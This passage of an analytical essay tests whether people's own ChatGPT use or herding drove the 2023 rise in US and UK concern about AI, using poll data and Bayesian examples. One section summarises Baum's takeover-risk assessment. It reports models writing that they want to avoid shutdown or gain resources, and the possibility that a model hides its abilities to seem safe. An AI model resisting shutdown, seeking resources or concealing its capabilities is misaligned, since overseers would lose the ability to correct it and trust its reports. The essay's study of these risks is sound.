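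News coverage could have raised r even among people who relied on their own chats. After reading Roose's column, someone might have opened the Bing chatbot, tried to provoke the same behaviour and taken an odd reply as sinister. She would have used the chatbot herself, but the column would have influenced what she tried and what she noticed. Films about rebellious machines had long given many people similar expectations.

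Researchers have measured r in a loosely similar setting, where several language models judge the same material. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Rewording the instructions barely changed the result. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts checked product labels. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Even unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, as *Agreement Overstates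 Evidence* (2026) notes about a panel of ten models equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

So putting the same question to one model in different words yields little new evidence. ChatGPT users asked different questions, though, and formed their own opinions of the answers, so Kohli's estimate for people is more useful. Ten people reading the same sentences provided as much evidence as 4.0 to 5.8 independent readers. That implies an r of about 0.08 to 0.16, which would limit a crowd of any size to the equivalent of 6 to 12 independent readers. This may overstate r for ChatGPT users, since the readers all saw the same sentences. But Kohli also counted the human majority's answer as correct, which hides any mistake that most people make, and those mistakes matter most here.

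A new model would have added more evidence than new users of the old one did. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, people who had used ChatGPT since the winter could compare two models released a few months apart. This comparison was evidence about the pace of progress that no number of further chats with the older model could have provided. But GPT-4 was not fully independent evidence, because it came from the same company.

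### From a striking chat to the chance of catastrophe

Even an independent chat must be relevant to the danger to count as evidence about it. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 20% chance that very capable AI is near. She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if such AI is near and 2% if it isn't. Her overall estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is then 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%).

One evening ChatGPT does something that astonishes her. Suppose such a chat is twice as likely if very capable AI is near, a likelihood ratio of 2. Her odds that it is near then rise from 1 to 4 (20%) to 2 to 4 (33%), and her estimate of the probability of catastrophe rises to 4.7% (0.333 × 10% + 0.667 × 2%). The chat has raised her estimate that very capable AI is near by 13 percentage points, but her estimate of catastrophe by only about one. As evidence of catastrophe, the chat has a likelihood ratio of only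 1.3.

Even if a million chats convinced Clara that very capable AI was certainly near, she would put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She would go higher only if she changed her mind about what such AI would do.

Her chat did not supply the 10% and the 2% either. There is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, so she must have taken these figures from arguments, other people's judgment or her own guesswork. If she had read Yudkowsky and concluded that catastrophe was 50% likely once very capable AI arrived, the same chat would have raised her overall estimate from 11.6% to 18%. She might then have said, sincerely, that ChatGPT had frightened her, although the chat would have moved her far less without his arguments.

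A chat can also change the 10% itself. If ChatGPT astonished Clara and also seemed hostile, she might raise that figure to 20%, which would bring her overall estimate to 8%. If it astonished her but did exactly what she asked, she might lower the figure to 5%. Her overall estimate would then be 3%, lower than before she used ChatGPT, even though she now thought very capable AI was more likely to arrive soon.

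### What the models of 2023 revealed

How much a chat could show about such a catastrophe depends on what an AI system would need to cause one. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute examined one form, in which AI systems take control of the world with disastrous results. He treats the risk as the probability that a system could take over, multiplied by the probability that catastrophe would follow if it could.

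Baum used earlier theoretical work to list six abilities that a takeover might require: increasing one's own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing new technology and doing economically valuable work. The second probability depends on a seventh characteristic, dangerous goals. He then compared this list with published evidence about the language models of the time.

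Baum found that the models had a little of every ability, but with large gaps. Strategic planning, which he considers arguably the most important, was among the weakest. In one test he cites, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. It produced "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we". In hacking and scientific research, people were using the models as tools, and the models weren't pursuing projects of their own. Some models had improved by training on their own answers, but only in particular areas such as coding and mathematical word problems. Baum thought the models were most promising at manipulating people and at economic work, but even there their invented facts were a serious drawback.

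Ordinary users were most likely to see ChatGPT do things it did well, such as writing persuasive prose and helping with office work. A teacher or a shopkeeper had little occasion to test whether it could break into a computer network or improve its own design. If users generalised from the tasks they tried, many will have overrated the program, and adding more users would not have corrected that shared error. Some will have found its weaknesses, for example by giving it a puzzle that required planning.

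A model's goals are even harder to judge from a conversation. Researchers had reported models writing that they wanted to avoid being shut off or to acquire resources. Baum points out that this shows only that a model can produce such text when given certain prompts, perhaps because its training data contained similar text. The same caution applies to Roose's exchange with Bing, and to Clara if she doubles her 10% because of a hostile reply. It also applies to reassuring chats, since Baum could not rule out that a model might hide its abilities to seem safe, though he saw this as a general difficulty with AI systems and not as evidence against these particular models.

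He concluded that models of that period were unlikely, perhaps very unlikely, to be capable of takeover. He was less sure about later models, because experts disagreed about whether larger versions of the same technology would gain the missing abilities, and existing models had already surprised people with what they could do. Many users had been surprised in the same way in 2023. Their surprise was evidence about the pace of progress, which bears on Clara's 20% much more than on her 10%.

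Baum finished the paper in July 2024, and his verdict doesn't apply to newer systems. By September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was telling Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities. People who inferred from ChatGPT that much more capable AI was close were right. The growth in capabilities doesn't show whether they were also right to fear a catastrophe.

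### Shared evidence is not herding

Someone who defends the first-hand explanation can accept all of these discounts and still object that a shared signal may be a good one. If everyone in a town reads the same accurate thermometer, their reports aren't independent, but they are still right about the temperature. In Dietrich and List's model, the quality of a crowd's evidence limits its reliability, so a crowd with excellent evidence can be very reliable. It can also be more reliable than one person with the same evidence. In the example where the evidence was right 80% of the time, a majority was also right 80% of the time, but a lone user was right only 62% of the time because one user can easily misread what she sees. ChatGPT's answers could change with a slight rewording of the question, so its abilities were hard to judge from one evening's use but could be judged well from a million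 people's.

Even twenty independent observations can be strong evidence. If each were twice as likely when very capable AI is near, together they would multiply the odds that it is near by about a million. Counting a million users as only twenty observations would therefore hardly change the conclusion about whether such AI is near, and Clara's estimate of catastrophe would still rise no higher than 10%.

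ChatGPT users can be independent of other people's alarm without being independent of each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann list informational cascades and opinion leaders, whom others follow blindly, among the harmful forms of dependence. In both, one person's opinion affects another's. But users who had never read about AI risk would still have had correlated opinions, because they had all used the same program.

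If ChatGPT had been a worse program, users who relied on their own chats would have been less impressed, and probably fewer of them would have worried, whereas people in a cascade would probably have acted as before. People who respond to the same evidence can all be wrong together, but their opinion still depends on what the program does.

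## How many people had used ChatGPT when concern rose

First-hand use can explain the alarm only if enough people had used a chatbot by the time concern rose. In the United States, most people had not. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that 14% of adults had used ChatGPT and 42% had heard nothing about it, based on a survey of 10,701 adults from 13 to 19 March 2023. GPT-4 came out during the survey, and the pause letter came out three days after the survey ended. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the share of users had reached 18% by 17 to 23 July, based on a survey of 5,057 adults.

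These two figures come from different questions. In March, people who had heard of ChatGPT were asked whether they had used it for entertainment, to learn something new or for work, and the 14% had done at least one of these. In July, half of those who had heard of it were instead asked "Have you ever used ChatGPT?", according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* (2023). The other half got the March list again, which allows a fairer comparison. Among people who had heard of ChatGPT, the share who had used it for entertainment went from 19% to 20%, and the share who had used it to learn something went from 14% to 19%. The share of adults who had heard of it also grew, from 58% to about 75%. As a share of all adults, those who had used it for entertainment therefore rose from about 11% to 15%, and those who had used it to learn something from about 8% to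 14%.

Concern rose by more. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% of 11,201 adults surveyed from 31 July to 6 August 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). It had been 37% in 2021, so there was hardly any upward trend before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that, over the same period, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who felt more excited fell from 15% to 10%. Many of the newly concerned probably had mixed feelings before, so their views had to change only slightly.

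There is one reading of this question for each year, so it can't show whether concern rose before or after the open letters.

### The hundred million users

The low American figures may seem to conflict with the best-known statistic about ChatGPT, that it had 100 million users within two months. The Reuters article *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) attributes that figure to analysts at the bank UBS, who estimated the number of monthly users in January from web traffic data. The same data showed an average of about 13 million visitors a day. If both numbers are right, the average user visited on about four days that month.

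OpenAI's figures make the estimate plausible but don't confirm it. In November 2023, Altman announced 100 million weekly users, as Brady (2023) reported in *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*. A weekly count leaves out people who visit less often, so the monthly number must have been higher by then, but this doesn't show what it was ten months earlier. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) followed the product's growth from its launch to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults, or more than half a billion people, had adopted it. A hundred million users in January 2023 would have been less than 2% of the world's adults.

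The polls are consistent with the worldwide total of 100 million users, because 14 percent of American adults is about 36 million people. That total was enormous for a new product, but most people in most countries had still never used ChatGPT and could not judge it from experience.

Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's early adopters were disproportionately male. In early 2023, about 80% of weekly users had typically male first names, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). The gap was narrower among Americans who had ever tried ChatGPT. In July 2023, 29% of the men who had heard of it had used it, compared with 19% of the women. Women seem to have been less likely to try ChatGPT and much less likely to keep using it.

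### How much of the rise users could account for

These figures limit how much of the rise could have come directly from people's own use. Suppose that only users changed their minds, and that before they tried ChatGPT, 38% of them were concerned, the same as everyone else. If the other 62% of users all became concerned, the national figure would rise by 0.18 × 62, or about 11 points, which is less than the actual rise of 14 points.

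Users could account for all 14 points only if no more than 22% of them were concerned at the start and all of them were concerned by August. Users were younger than average, and younger adults were less concerned, but even among adults under 30, the least concerned age group, 29% were concerned in December 2022. If users had started at 29%, they could have added at most 13 points.

It's also very unlikely that every user became concerned, because their experiences with ChatGPT varied so much. When Pew Research Center asked users in March how useful it had been, 35% said extremely or very useful, 39% somewhat useful, and 27% not very or not at all useful. If concern among users had instead risen by 16 points, slightly more than the 14-point rise in the population as a whole, users would have contributed about 3 of those 14 points.

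Results by age make the argument much stronger. The use figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026). The last column repeats the calculation for each age group, using that group's level of concern in December 2022.

| Age | Had used ChatGPT, July 2023 | More concerned than excited, December 2022 | More concerned than excited, August 2023 | Rise in points | Most that users could add |
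|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 29% | 42% | 13 | 23 |
| 30–49 | 21% | 34% | 48% | 14 | 14 |
| 50–64 | 13% | 43% | 59% | 16 | 7 |
| 65 and over | 4% | 45% | 61% | 16 | 2 |

Adults under 30 were about eight times as likely as those aged 65 and over to have used ChatGPT, yet concern rose slightly less among the younger group. Own use could explain at most 2 points of the 16-point rise in the oldest group, or 4 if none of its users had been concerned beforehand. People aged 50 and over make up nearly half of American adults, so about half of the national rise took place in age groups where few people had used ChatGPT.

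Among adults under 30, the most that people's own use of ChatGPT could have raised concern is well above the actual rise, so own use could in principle explain all of it. But something else must have raised concern among older people, and it probably reached younger people too.

### People who had heard a lot and people who had heard a little

The August survey also divided people by how much they had heard about AI. Among those who had heard a lot, the share more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 47%. Among those who had heard a little, it rose 19 points to 58%. This second group was much larger, at 56% of adults. In August, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, and about 32 of those 52 percentage points came from people who had heard a little.

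More people were hearing about AI, but that alone doesn't explain the rise in concern. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26% of Americans had heard a lot about AI in 2022 and 33% in 2023. In both years, these people were less concerned than those who had heard a little. If people had only moved from the second group to the first and adopted its typical view, national concern would have fallen slightly.

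Neither explanation predicted this pattern. People who had heard a lot about AI had presumably seen more warnings, and more of them had probably used ChatGPT, so under either explanation their concern should have risen most. People who barely followed the subject may have picked up the tone of the headlines and little else, which would favour herding. But the two groups did not contain the same people in August as in December. If the less concerned people in the "a little" group went on to hear a lot about AI, concern among those who remained would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind.

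### What could raise the ceiling

Fairly small errors could overturn the national calculation. Only 1,895 people answered the July question about ever having used ChatGPT, so the 18% could be off by about two points. If 20% of people had actually used it and concern had actually risen by 12 points, there would be just enough users to account for the rise, provided that all of them had become concerned.

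Other chatbots matter more, because the July question was only about ChatGPT, and someone who had used only Microsoft's Bing chatbot would have counted as a non-user. If 23% of adults had used any chatbot by August, which is possible, the ceiling would reach 14 points. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 33% of adults had used a chatbot by the summer of 2024, while a poll earlier that year found that 23% had used ChatGPT. The same ratio in 2023 would mean about 26% had used a chatbot. This is probably too high, since ChatGPT's rivals were newer then and the 2024 polls were months apart.

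Some polls found far more use. In YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2023), conducted from 24 to 27 January, 52% of 1,000 American citizens said they used AI tools: 6% very often, 17% somewhat often and 29% not very often. With that many users, the whole rise could have occurred if fewer than half of the users who were not already concerned had changed their minds. But YouGov polls volunteers from its online panel, who may be keener on technology than most people. "AI tools" also covers much more than chatbots. A telephone poll that same week, by Monmouth University (2023), found that 46% of Americans used voice recognition such as Siri or Alexa at least once a week, and many of YouGov's respondents may have had such programs in mind.

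The polling company CivicScience (2023) asked specifically about ChatGPT and got figures closer to Pew's. It found that 5% of American adults were users in December 2022 and 14% about ten months later. If the 14% is accurate, it would lower the ceiling to 9 points.

The result for people aged 65 and over holds after all of these corrections. At least 29% of them would have had to use a chatbot by August 2023 for their own use to explain a 16-point rise in concern. Even by February 2026, only 19% had used ChatGPT.

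This limit applies only to the effect of people's own use. Users could also have changed other people's opinions by showing them what ChatGPT had written, so older Americans may have become concerned without following anyone's warnings. But most of them were reacting to something other than their own use of ChatGPT.

### Worry about human extinction

From 26 to 30 January 2023, Monmouth University asked 805 American adults how worried they were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. A quarter were very worried and another 30% were somewhat worried. The combined 55% was up from 44% in the spring of 2015, when Monmouth asked 1,005 adults the same question.

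The timing fits neither explanation well. The January poll came before Roose's column and both open letters, so those warnings can't have caused the rise. Few people had used ChatGPT by then either. If 14% had, the share Pew found in March, they could account for at most 8 points of the 11-point rise. The margin of error was 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, so the true rise may have been 8 points or less. But it could have happened at any time in the eight years between the polls, and a third poll suggests that much of it came before ChatGPT. The television station KREM reported that 57% of 1,004 registered voters told the pollster Scott Rasmussen in 2019 that AI was a threat to the human race. Calling something a threat is not the same as worrying about it, so this result can't be compared directly with the other two, but the idea that AI could cause extinction was clearly familiar by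 then.

Answers to Monmouth's other questions hardly changed. In 2015, 42% expected AI to do society more harm than good, and in 2023, 41% did. The share who thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. In 2023, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as likely to worry about extinction as those who had heard very little. People aged 55 and over were the most likely to worry, at 61%, and those aged 18 to 34 were the least likely, at 46%, though the younger group had heard more about AI.

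British polls do show a jump in 2023. YouGov (2023) had repeatedly asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share who chose robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. YouGov published the 2023 results shortly after the extinction statement. No other cause had gained since 2022, but nuclear war still led at 55%, followed by climate change at 38% and pandemics at 29%.

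More people named AI as a possible cause of human extinction, but the share who thought humanity was likely to die out in their own lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%. The increase in people naming AI looks like the availability heuristic, since someone who had just seen the extinction statement in the news would easily have thought of AI when asked for three causes. The steady 9% to 11% doesn't rule out an effect of people's own chats, though. Clara's astonishing evening with ChatGPT raised her estimate of the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point, which this poll would probably not have picked up.

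In 2023, 64% of Britons wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points in a year. Support for such plans had already grown by 17 points between 2016 and 2022, before most people had heard of a chatbot.

### What happened as use grew

If using a chatbot tends to make people more concerned, the Pew series should show concern still rising after 2023, as many more people tried one.

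| Year | Had used ChatGPT | Had heard a lot about AI | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 26% | 38% |
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 52% |
| 2024 | 23% | 40% | 51% |
| 2025 | 34% | 47% | 50% |
| 2026 | 44% | – | 52% |

Use more than doubled, while concern was the same in June 2026 as in August 2023. The 2026 question about use had new wording and covered other chatbots as well, so the last change in that column is uncertain. But Pew Research Center (2025), using the old question, found that 34% had used ChatGPT, already nearly double the 2023 share. Other pollsters also found widespread use. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll, 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research topics that interested them. About 35% of registered voters had used ChatGPT in the past week, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*.

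This is strong evidence against a large and lasting effect of use, but only moderate evidence against a small one. If trying ChatGPT made people 16 points more likely to be concerned, the additional users since 2023, about 26% of adults, would have raised the national figure by only 4 points. A change of that size would probably have shown up in samples of several thousand people, but another factor, such as growing familiarity, could have offset it.

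A supporter of the first-hand explanation could also reply that 2023 was different from later years. Someone who first used ChatGPT in 2025 had probably seen its output many times already, and so learned much less from trying it than someone who first used it in December 2022. Later users may also have been people who expected to like it. Chatbots had also become more useful. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% thought they hurt it.

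The same test counts equally against the simplest form of the herding account. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by 14 points between 2023 and 2025, but concern did not rise with it. Concern did not fade either, as it might have if it had rested only on a few months of frightening headlines. A purely informational cascade would also have had many chances to break over three years, as tens of millions of people gained their own experience of chatbots.

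The flat national figure conceals large differences by age.

| Age | Had used ChatGPT, 2023 | Had used ChatGPT, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2023 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 61% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 55% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 37% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 19% | 61% | 59% |

Adults under 30 fit the first-hand explanation best because their use and concern both rose a great deal, although the two did not rise together. Between 2023 and 2024, use in this group grew by 10 points while concern fell from 42% to 39%. Between 2025 and 2026, use grew by only 3 points while concern rose from 47% to 55%. Among people aged 50 to 64, use nearly tripled and concern fell by 12 points. People aged 30 to 49 took up ChatGPT faster than any other age group, and their concern barely changed.

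Worry about jobs may be part of what changed for young adults. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States rose from 61% to 73%, according to Pew Research Center. Among all adults it rose from 64% to 71%, so this worry grew while the broader measure of concern stayed flat. A young office worker could have reached that view by watching a chatbot do her tasks or by reading about layoffs. Figures for whole age groups can't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't show whether the people who became more worried were the ones using chatbots.

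## Whether users were more worried than non-users

From 3 to 6 April 2023, about two weeks after the pause letter, the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,203 American adults about both their use of AI and their worries about it, so the results can show whether the worried people were the users. *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) groups them by how often they had used "any AI applications" in the past month, with ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard as examples. Of these adults, 355 had used one at least weekly, 377 had used one less often and 1,471 had not used any.

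Among weekly users, 70% (249 of 355) were very or somewhat concerned that AI posed an existential threat to humans, compared with 60% of non-users (887 of 1,471). Morning Consult concluded in its article on the results, *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, that "more interaction with AI leads to more concern". If that were right, it would be some of the best evidence for the first-hand explanation.

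### People without an opinion

Most of the ten-point gap exists because non-users were more likely to have no view. On the existential question, 17% of non-users answered "don't know" or "no opinion", compared with 5% of weekly users. Weekly users were more likely to say they were concerned, but also slightly more likely to say they were unconcerned (25% to 23%). Among people who gave an opinion, 74% of weekly users and 72% of non-users were concerned. Chance could easily produce a two-point difference between groups of this size.

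The same thing happens with most of the poll's other questions about concern.

| Very or somewhat concerned about | Weekly users, all answers | Non-users, all answers | Weekly users with an opinion | Non-users with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI posing an existential threat | 70% | 60% | 74% | 72% |
| AI thinking and acting without human input | 68% | 61% | 71% | 74% |
| AI becoming sentient | 66% | 52% | 70% | 65% |
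| The current state of AI | 67% | 54% | 69% | 66% |
| The future of AI innovation | 72% | 60% | 73% | 73% |

The figures for all respondents fairly describe the public in April 2023, since people with no opinion weren't worried. But they mix differences in whether people had an opinion with differences in what that opinion was. The pollster's conclusion is about what people thought, and users and non-users who had an opinion thought nearly the same. Excluding the "don't knows" can even reverse a comparison. In this poll, 64% of men and 61% of women were concerned about an existential threat, but among those with an opinion, the figures were 71% of men and 74% of women.

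When asked about the current state of AI, 40% of weekly users said they were "very concerned", compared with 18% of non-users. Excluding "don't know" answers, the figures were 41% and 23%, a gap far too large to be chance. On the other four questions, the gap in "very concerned" answers was only four to seven points after the same exclusion.

If use made people more worried, occasional users should be more worried than non-users and less worried than weekly users. Concern about the current state of AI followed this pattern. Among those with an opinion, 23% of non-users, 27% of occasional users and 41% of weekly users were very concerned. Concern about the existential threat did not rise steadily with use, with 72% of non-users, 71% of occasional users and 74% of weekly users at least somewhat concerned.

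Weekly users were not more common at both ends of the scale, as they would have been if some chats had strongly alarmed people and others had strongly reassured them, leaving the totals nearly equal. Among people with an opinion, about 12% of both weekly users and non-users were "very unconcerned" about an existential threat, and the figures for the current state of AI were almost the same.

The company suggested that users worried more because they had seen chatbots make things up, but its questionnaire did not ask about such errors. The explanation also fits poorly with another of its results. 83% of weekly users thought existing AI tools could achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task a human can, compared with 70% of all adults. Seeing a chatbot make things up might lead someone to distrust it, but would be an odd reason to think it is close to matching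 human abilities.

### Selection effects

Even a large gap in worry between users and non-users would not show that using ChatGPT caused it. People choose whether to try a chatbot, and those who do may already differ from the rest in ways that make them more or less worried, which is known as a selection effect.

Users could be more worried about AI than non-users even if using a chatbot changed nobody's mind. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 400 follow news about AI. Three-quarters of them are worried about AI, and half use a chatbot. Of the other 600, half are worried and one in ten uses a chatbot. If users and non-users within each group are equally likely to be worried, then 180 of the town's 260 users (69%) are worried, compared with 420 of its 740 non-users (57%), a gap of 12 points.

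Now suppose that worry keeps people away from chatbots. The town still has 600 worried adults, but only one in ten of them uses a chatbot, while half of the 400 unworried adults do. There are again 260 users, but only 60 of them (23%) are worried, compared with 73% of non-users. A pollster who concluded from this that using chatbots reassures people would again be wrong.

A single survey can't show whether using AI shaped people's attitudes or their attitudes led them to use it. Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, such as age and income, but two people of the same age, sex and income can still differ in how much they like new technology, which could influence both their attitudes and their use of AI. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses a Pew survey and controls for eight characteristics, including education and political ideology, but still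 describes its analysis as non-causal.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), which uses British surveys from 2023 and 2024, reverses the pollster's assumption by treating concern about AI's effects on society as a possible explanation of how often people use it. The same data on use and worry could support either argument.

### How weekly users differed from non-users

Weekly users had heard far more than non-users about the ideas behind the warnings. Morning Consult found that 90% of weekly users had seen, read or heard a lot or some about artificial general intelligence (AGI), compared with 47% of non-users. The company also asked about the "singularity", the point at which such a system would surpass human intelligence. It counted 93% of weekly users and 49% of non-users as aware, meaning they had heard at least some about either idea.

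Of the people who were aware, 71% were concerned about an existential threat, compared with 50% of the rest. If concern had depended only on awareness, 69% of weekly users and 60% of non-users would have been concerned. The actual figures were 70% and 60%, so awareness could account for nearly the whole gap between users and non-users, "don't knows" included.

This calculation is rougher than a statistical control. Weekly users made up about a quarter of the aware group and so influenced its average. Using ChatGPT may also have led some people to read about AGI, in which case awareness was partly a result of use. Still, concern differed more by awareness than by use. Among people with an opinion, 75% of the aware and 67% of the unaware were concerned, a gap of about eight points, compared with two points between users and non-users.

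A study by Lee and others, cited in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), also separates knowledge of ChatGPT from use of it. People who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. In April 2023, the two groups overlapped heavily. The link between knowledge and concern does not prove herding, but it is hard to attribute users' concern to their chats when awareness explains it equally well.

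Awareness does less to explain why so many weekly users were very concerned about the current state of AI. By the same method, it accounts for about 6 of the 22 points in that gap. Weekly users differed from non-users in other ways too:

| | Share of weekly users | Share of non-users | Very concerned about the current state of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 71% | 40% | 29% |
| Postgraduate degree | 31% | 8% | 40% |
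| Income of $100,000 or more | 33% | 12% | 33% |
| All adults | – | – | 23% |

Men, people with postgraduate degrees and people with high incomes were all more likely than average to be very concerned, and were overrepresented among weekly users. Sex and education each account for about 4 points of the 22-point gap, and income for about 3. Since these traits overlap with one another and with awareness, their combined effect is probably less than the sum, and even the sum would leave some of the gap unexplained.

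### The preamble about Musk and Wozniak

Respondents read a short text saying that some technology companies claimed their systems had shown signs of AGI, and that prominent people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had called for a pause until the risks were manageable. They then judged what existing AI tools could do before rating their own concern.

Users and non-users read the same preamble, so it could have created a gap between them only by affecting them differently, which it may well have done. Weekly users had probably already heard of the pause letter, whereas some non-users were learning about it from the questionnaire. If the news alarmed those non-users, the preamble raised concern most among non-users and made the two groups look more alike than they had been before reading it. Alternatively, people who worked with technology may have given more weight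 to the two names.

The poll measured concern in people who had just received a warning. That makes it hard to use as a test of the first-hand explanation, but fairly well suited to testing the herding account, which predicts that users and non-users who have seen the same warnings will be about equally worried. On the existential question, users and non-users who had an opinion were about equally worried. An explanation based on second-hand evidence would predict much the same result.

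### Careless answers

Some people who take online surveys for a reward click through them without reading. The published tables list the strongest answer first ("multiple times a day" for using AI, "a lot" for having heard about AGI, and "very concerned" for worry). If the questionnaire used the same order, anyone who always chose the first option would have counted as a heavy user, well informed and very worried. A few such people could make use and worry look linked even if the two were unrelated among people who read the questions.

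If attentive weekly users were no more likely than non-users to be very concerned about the current state of AI (23% of those with an opinion), about 82 careless respondents among the weekly users would have been enough to raise that group's figure to 41%. Those 82 would make up less than 4% of the whole sample, but nearly a quarter of the weekly users.

One odd result suggests that some respondents may have answered carelessly. The 235 respondents who belonged to non-Christian religions were 11% of the sample but 31% of the weekly users. More than half of them had heard a lot about AGI, compared with 18% of all adults, and 46% were very concerned about the current state of AI, twice the overall share. Someone who picks a religion at random from a long list will probably pick a small one, so careless respondents tend to be overrepresented in small groups. The result could also have another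 explanation, such as these respondents being more often graduates or city dwellers, and the tables can't show which is right.

Careless answers alone probably don't explain the result. The same 82 people would presumably also have said they were very concerned about an existential threat. Without them, only 27% of the remaining weekly users with an opinion would have been very concerned about it, compared with 40% of non-users. Attentive users would then have been much less worried than non-users about an existential threat, but just as worried about present-day AI. That is possible, but it seems more likely that fewer people answered carelessly and that differences in awareness, education and sex explain the rest.

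The share of users in the sample is suspiciously high. A third said they had used an AI application in the past month, while Pew had found three weeks earlier that only 14% of Americans had ever used ChatGPT. As with YouGov's January poll, the broad wording and the kind of people who join online panels may explain part of the difference, and some respondents may have overstated their use.

### Other surveys from 2023

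For *Hope, fear, and AI*, a survey for the technology site The Verge, Jacob Kastrenakes and James Vincent polled 2,000 people about how they used AI and what frightened them. They had the same trouble with definitions. They asked about dedicated services such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, but companies were also adding AI features to established software. Pearson, in *Anxiety edging out excitement over our AI-everywhere future*, quotes them as saying that this made the definition of an AI tool "extremely fuzzy". When definitions are unclear, some users are counted as non-users and some non-users as users, which usually makes the two groups look more similar than they are. This could explain part of the near-equality in Morning Consult's results.

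Surveys that pool many countries can also make users look calmer than non-users when they are no calmer than their own neighbours. This will happen if chatbots are more popular in countries where people were already optimistic about technology. *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI)* (2024), a 21-country survey by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, asked about job loss, deepfakes and regulation, and found that attitudes differed by region.

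In Pew's August 2023 survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were less concerned than people who had heard a little. In Morning Consult's April poll, people who had heard of AGI were more concerned than those who had not. But the two polls asked different questions. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while Morning Consult asked only how concerned they were, so someone who was very excited and somewhat worried counted as concerned. If well-informed people are more likely to feel both, they will look less worried in Pew's survey and more worried in Morning Consult's. The same may well be true of weekly users, since most of them had also heard of AGI and presumably had some reason to keep using the tools.

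### Frequent users in 2025 and 2026

Most later surveys show that frequent users were less worried. For *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?* (2025), Gallup asked American adults whether AI is just the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use to improve their lives, or is very different from earlier technologies and threatens to harm people and society. The public split evenly, at 49% each, but 71% of daily users of generative AI chose the first view, compared with 35% of those who never used it.

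The 36-point gap is far larger than any in the April 2023 poll, and it runs in the opposite direction. Gallup concluded from it that acceptance may follow as use expands. Morning Consult used the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, and both inferences have the same weakness. So far, wider use has not made Americans as a whole less concerned.

Gallup's figures give a rough idea of how much of the gap might be due to selection. Users of personalised recommendations, such as those in film and shopping apps, were about 20 points more likely than non-users to see AI as something people would harness for good. The difference was similar for owners of smart devices such as robotic vacuum cleaners, and 27 points for users of virtual assistants such as Siri. Owning a robotic vacuum cleaner is unlikely to teach anyone much about the future of humanity, so a likelier reason is that people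 who are comfortable with technology buy more of it. If that comfort accounts for about 20 points, about 16 points of the 36-point gap for generative AI remain. Those could be an effect of use, or of stronger selection, because trying a chatbot is a more deliberate choice than receiving film recommendations. In the same poll, 64% of adults planned to avoid AI in their own lives for as long as possible, and people with that plan are unlikely to become daily users.

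Gallup and Microsoft found a similar pattern across 37 countries in 2026. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people who used AI more often generally trusted it more and felt better about it. Negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones in only three countries, including the United States, and several other rich Western countries also ranked near the top for worry. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, called causality the biggest unanswered question. Experience may make people comfortable with AI, or trusting people may be more willing to use it.

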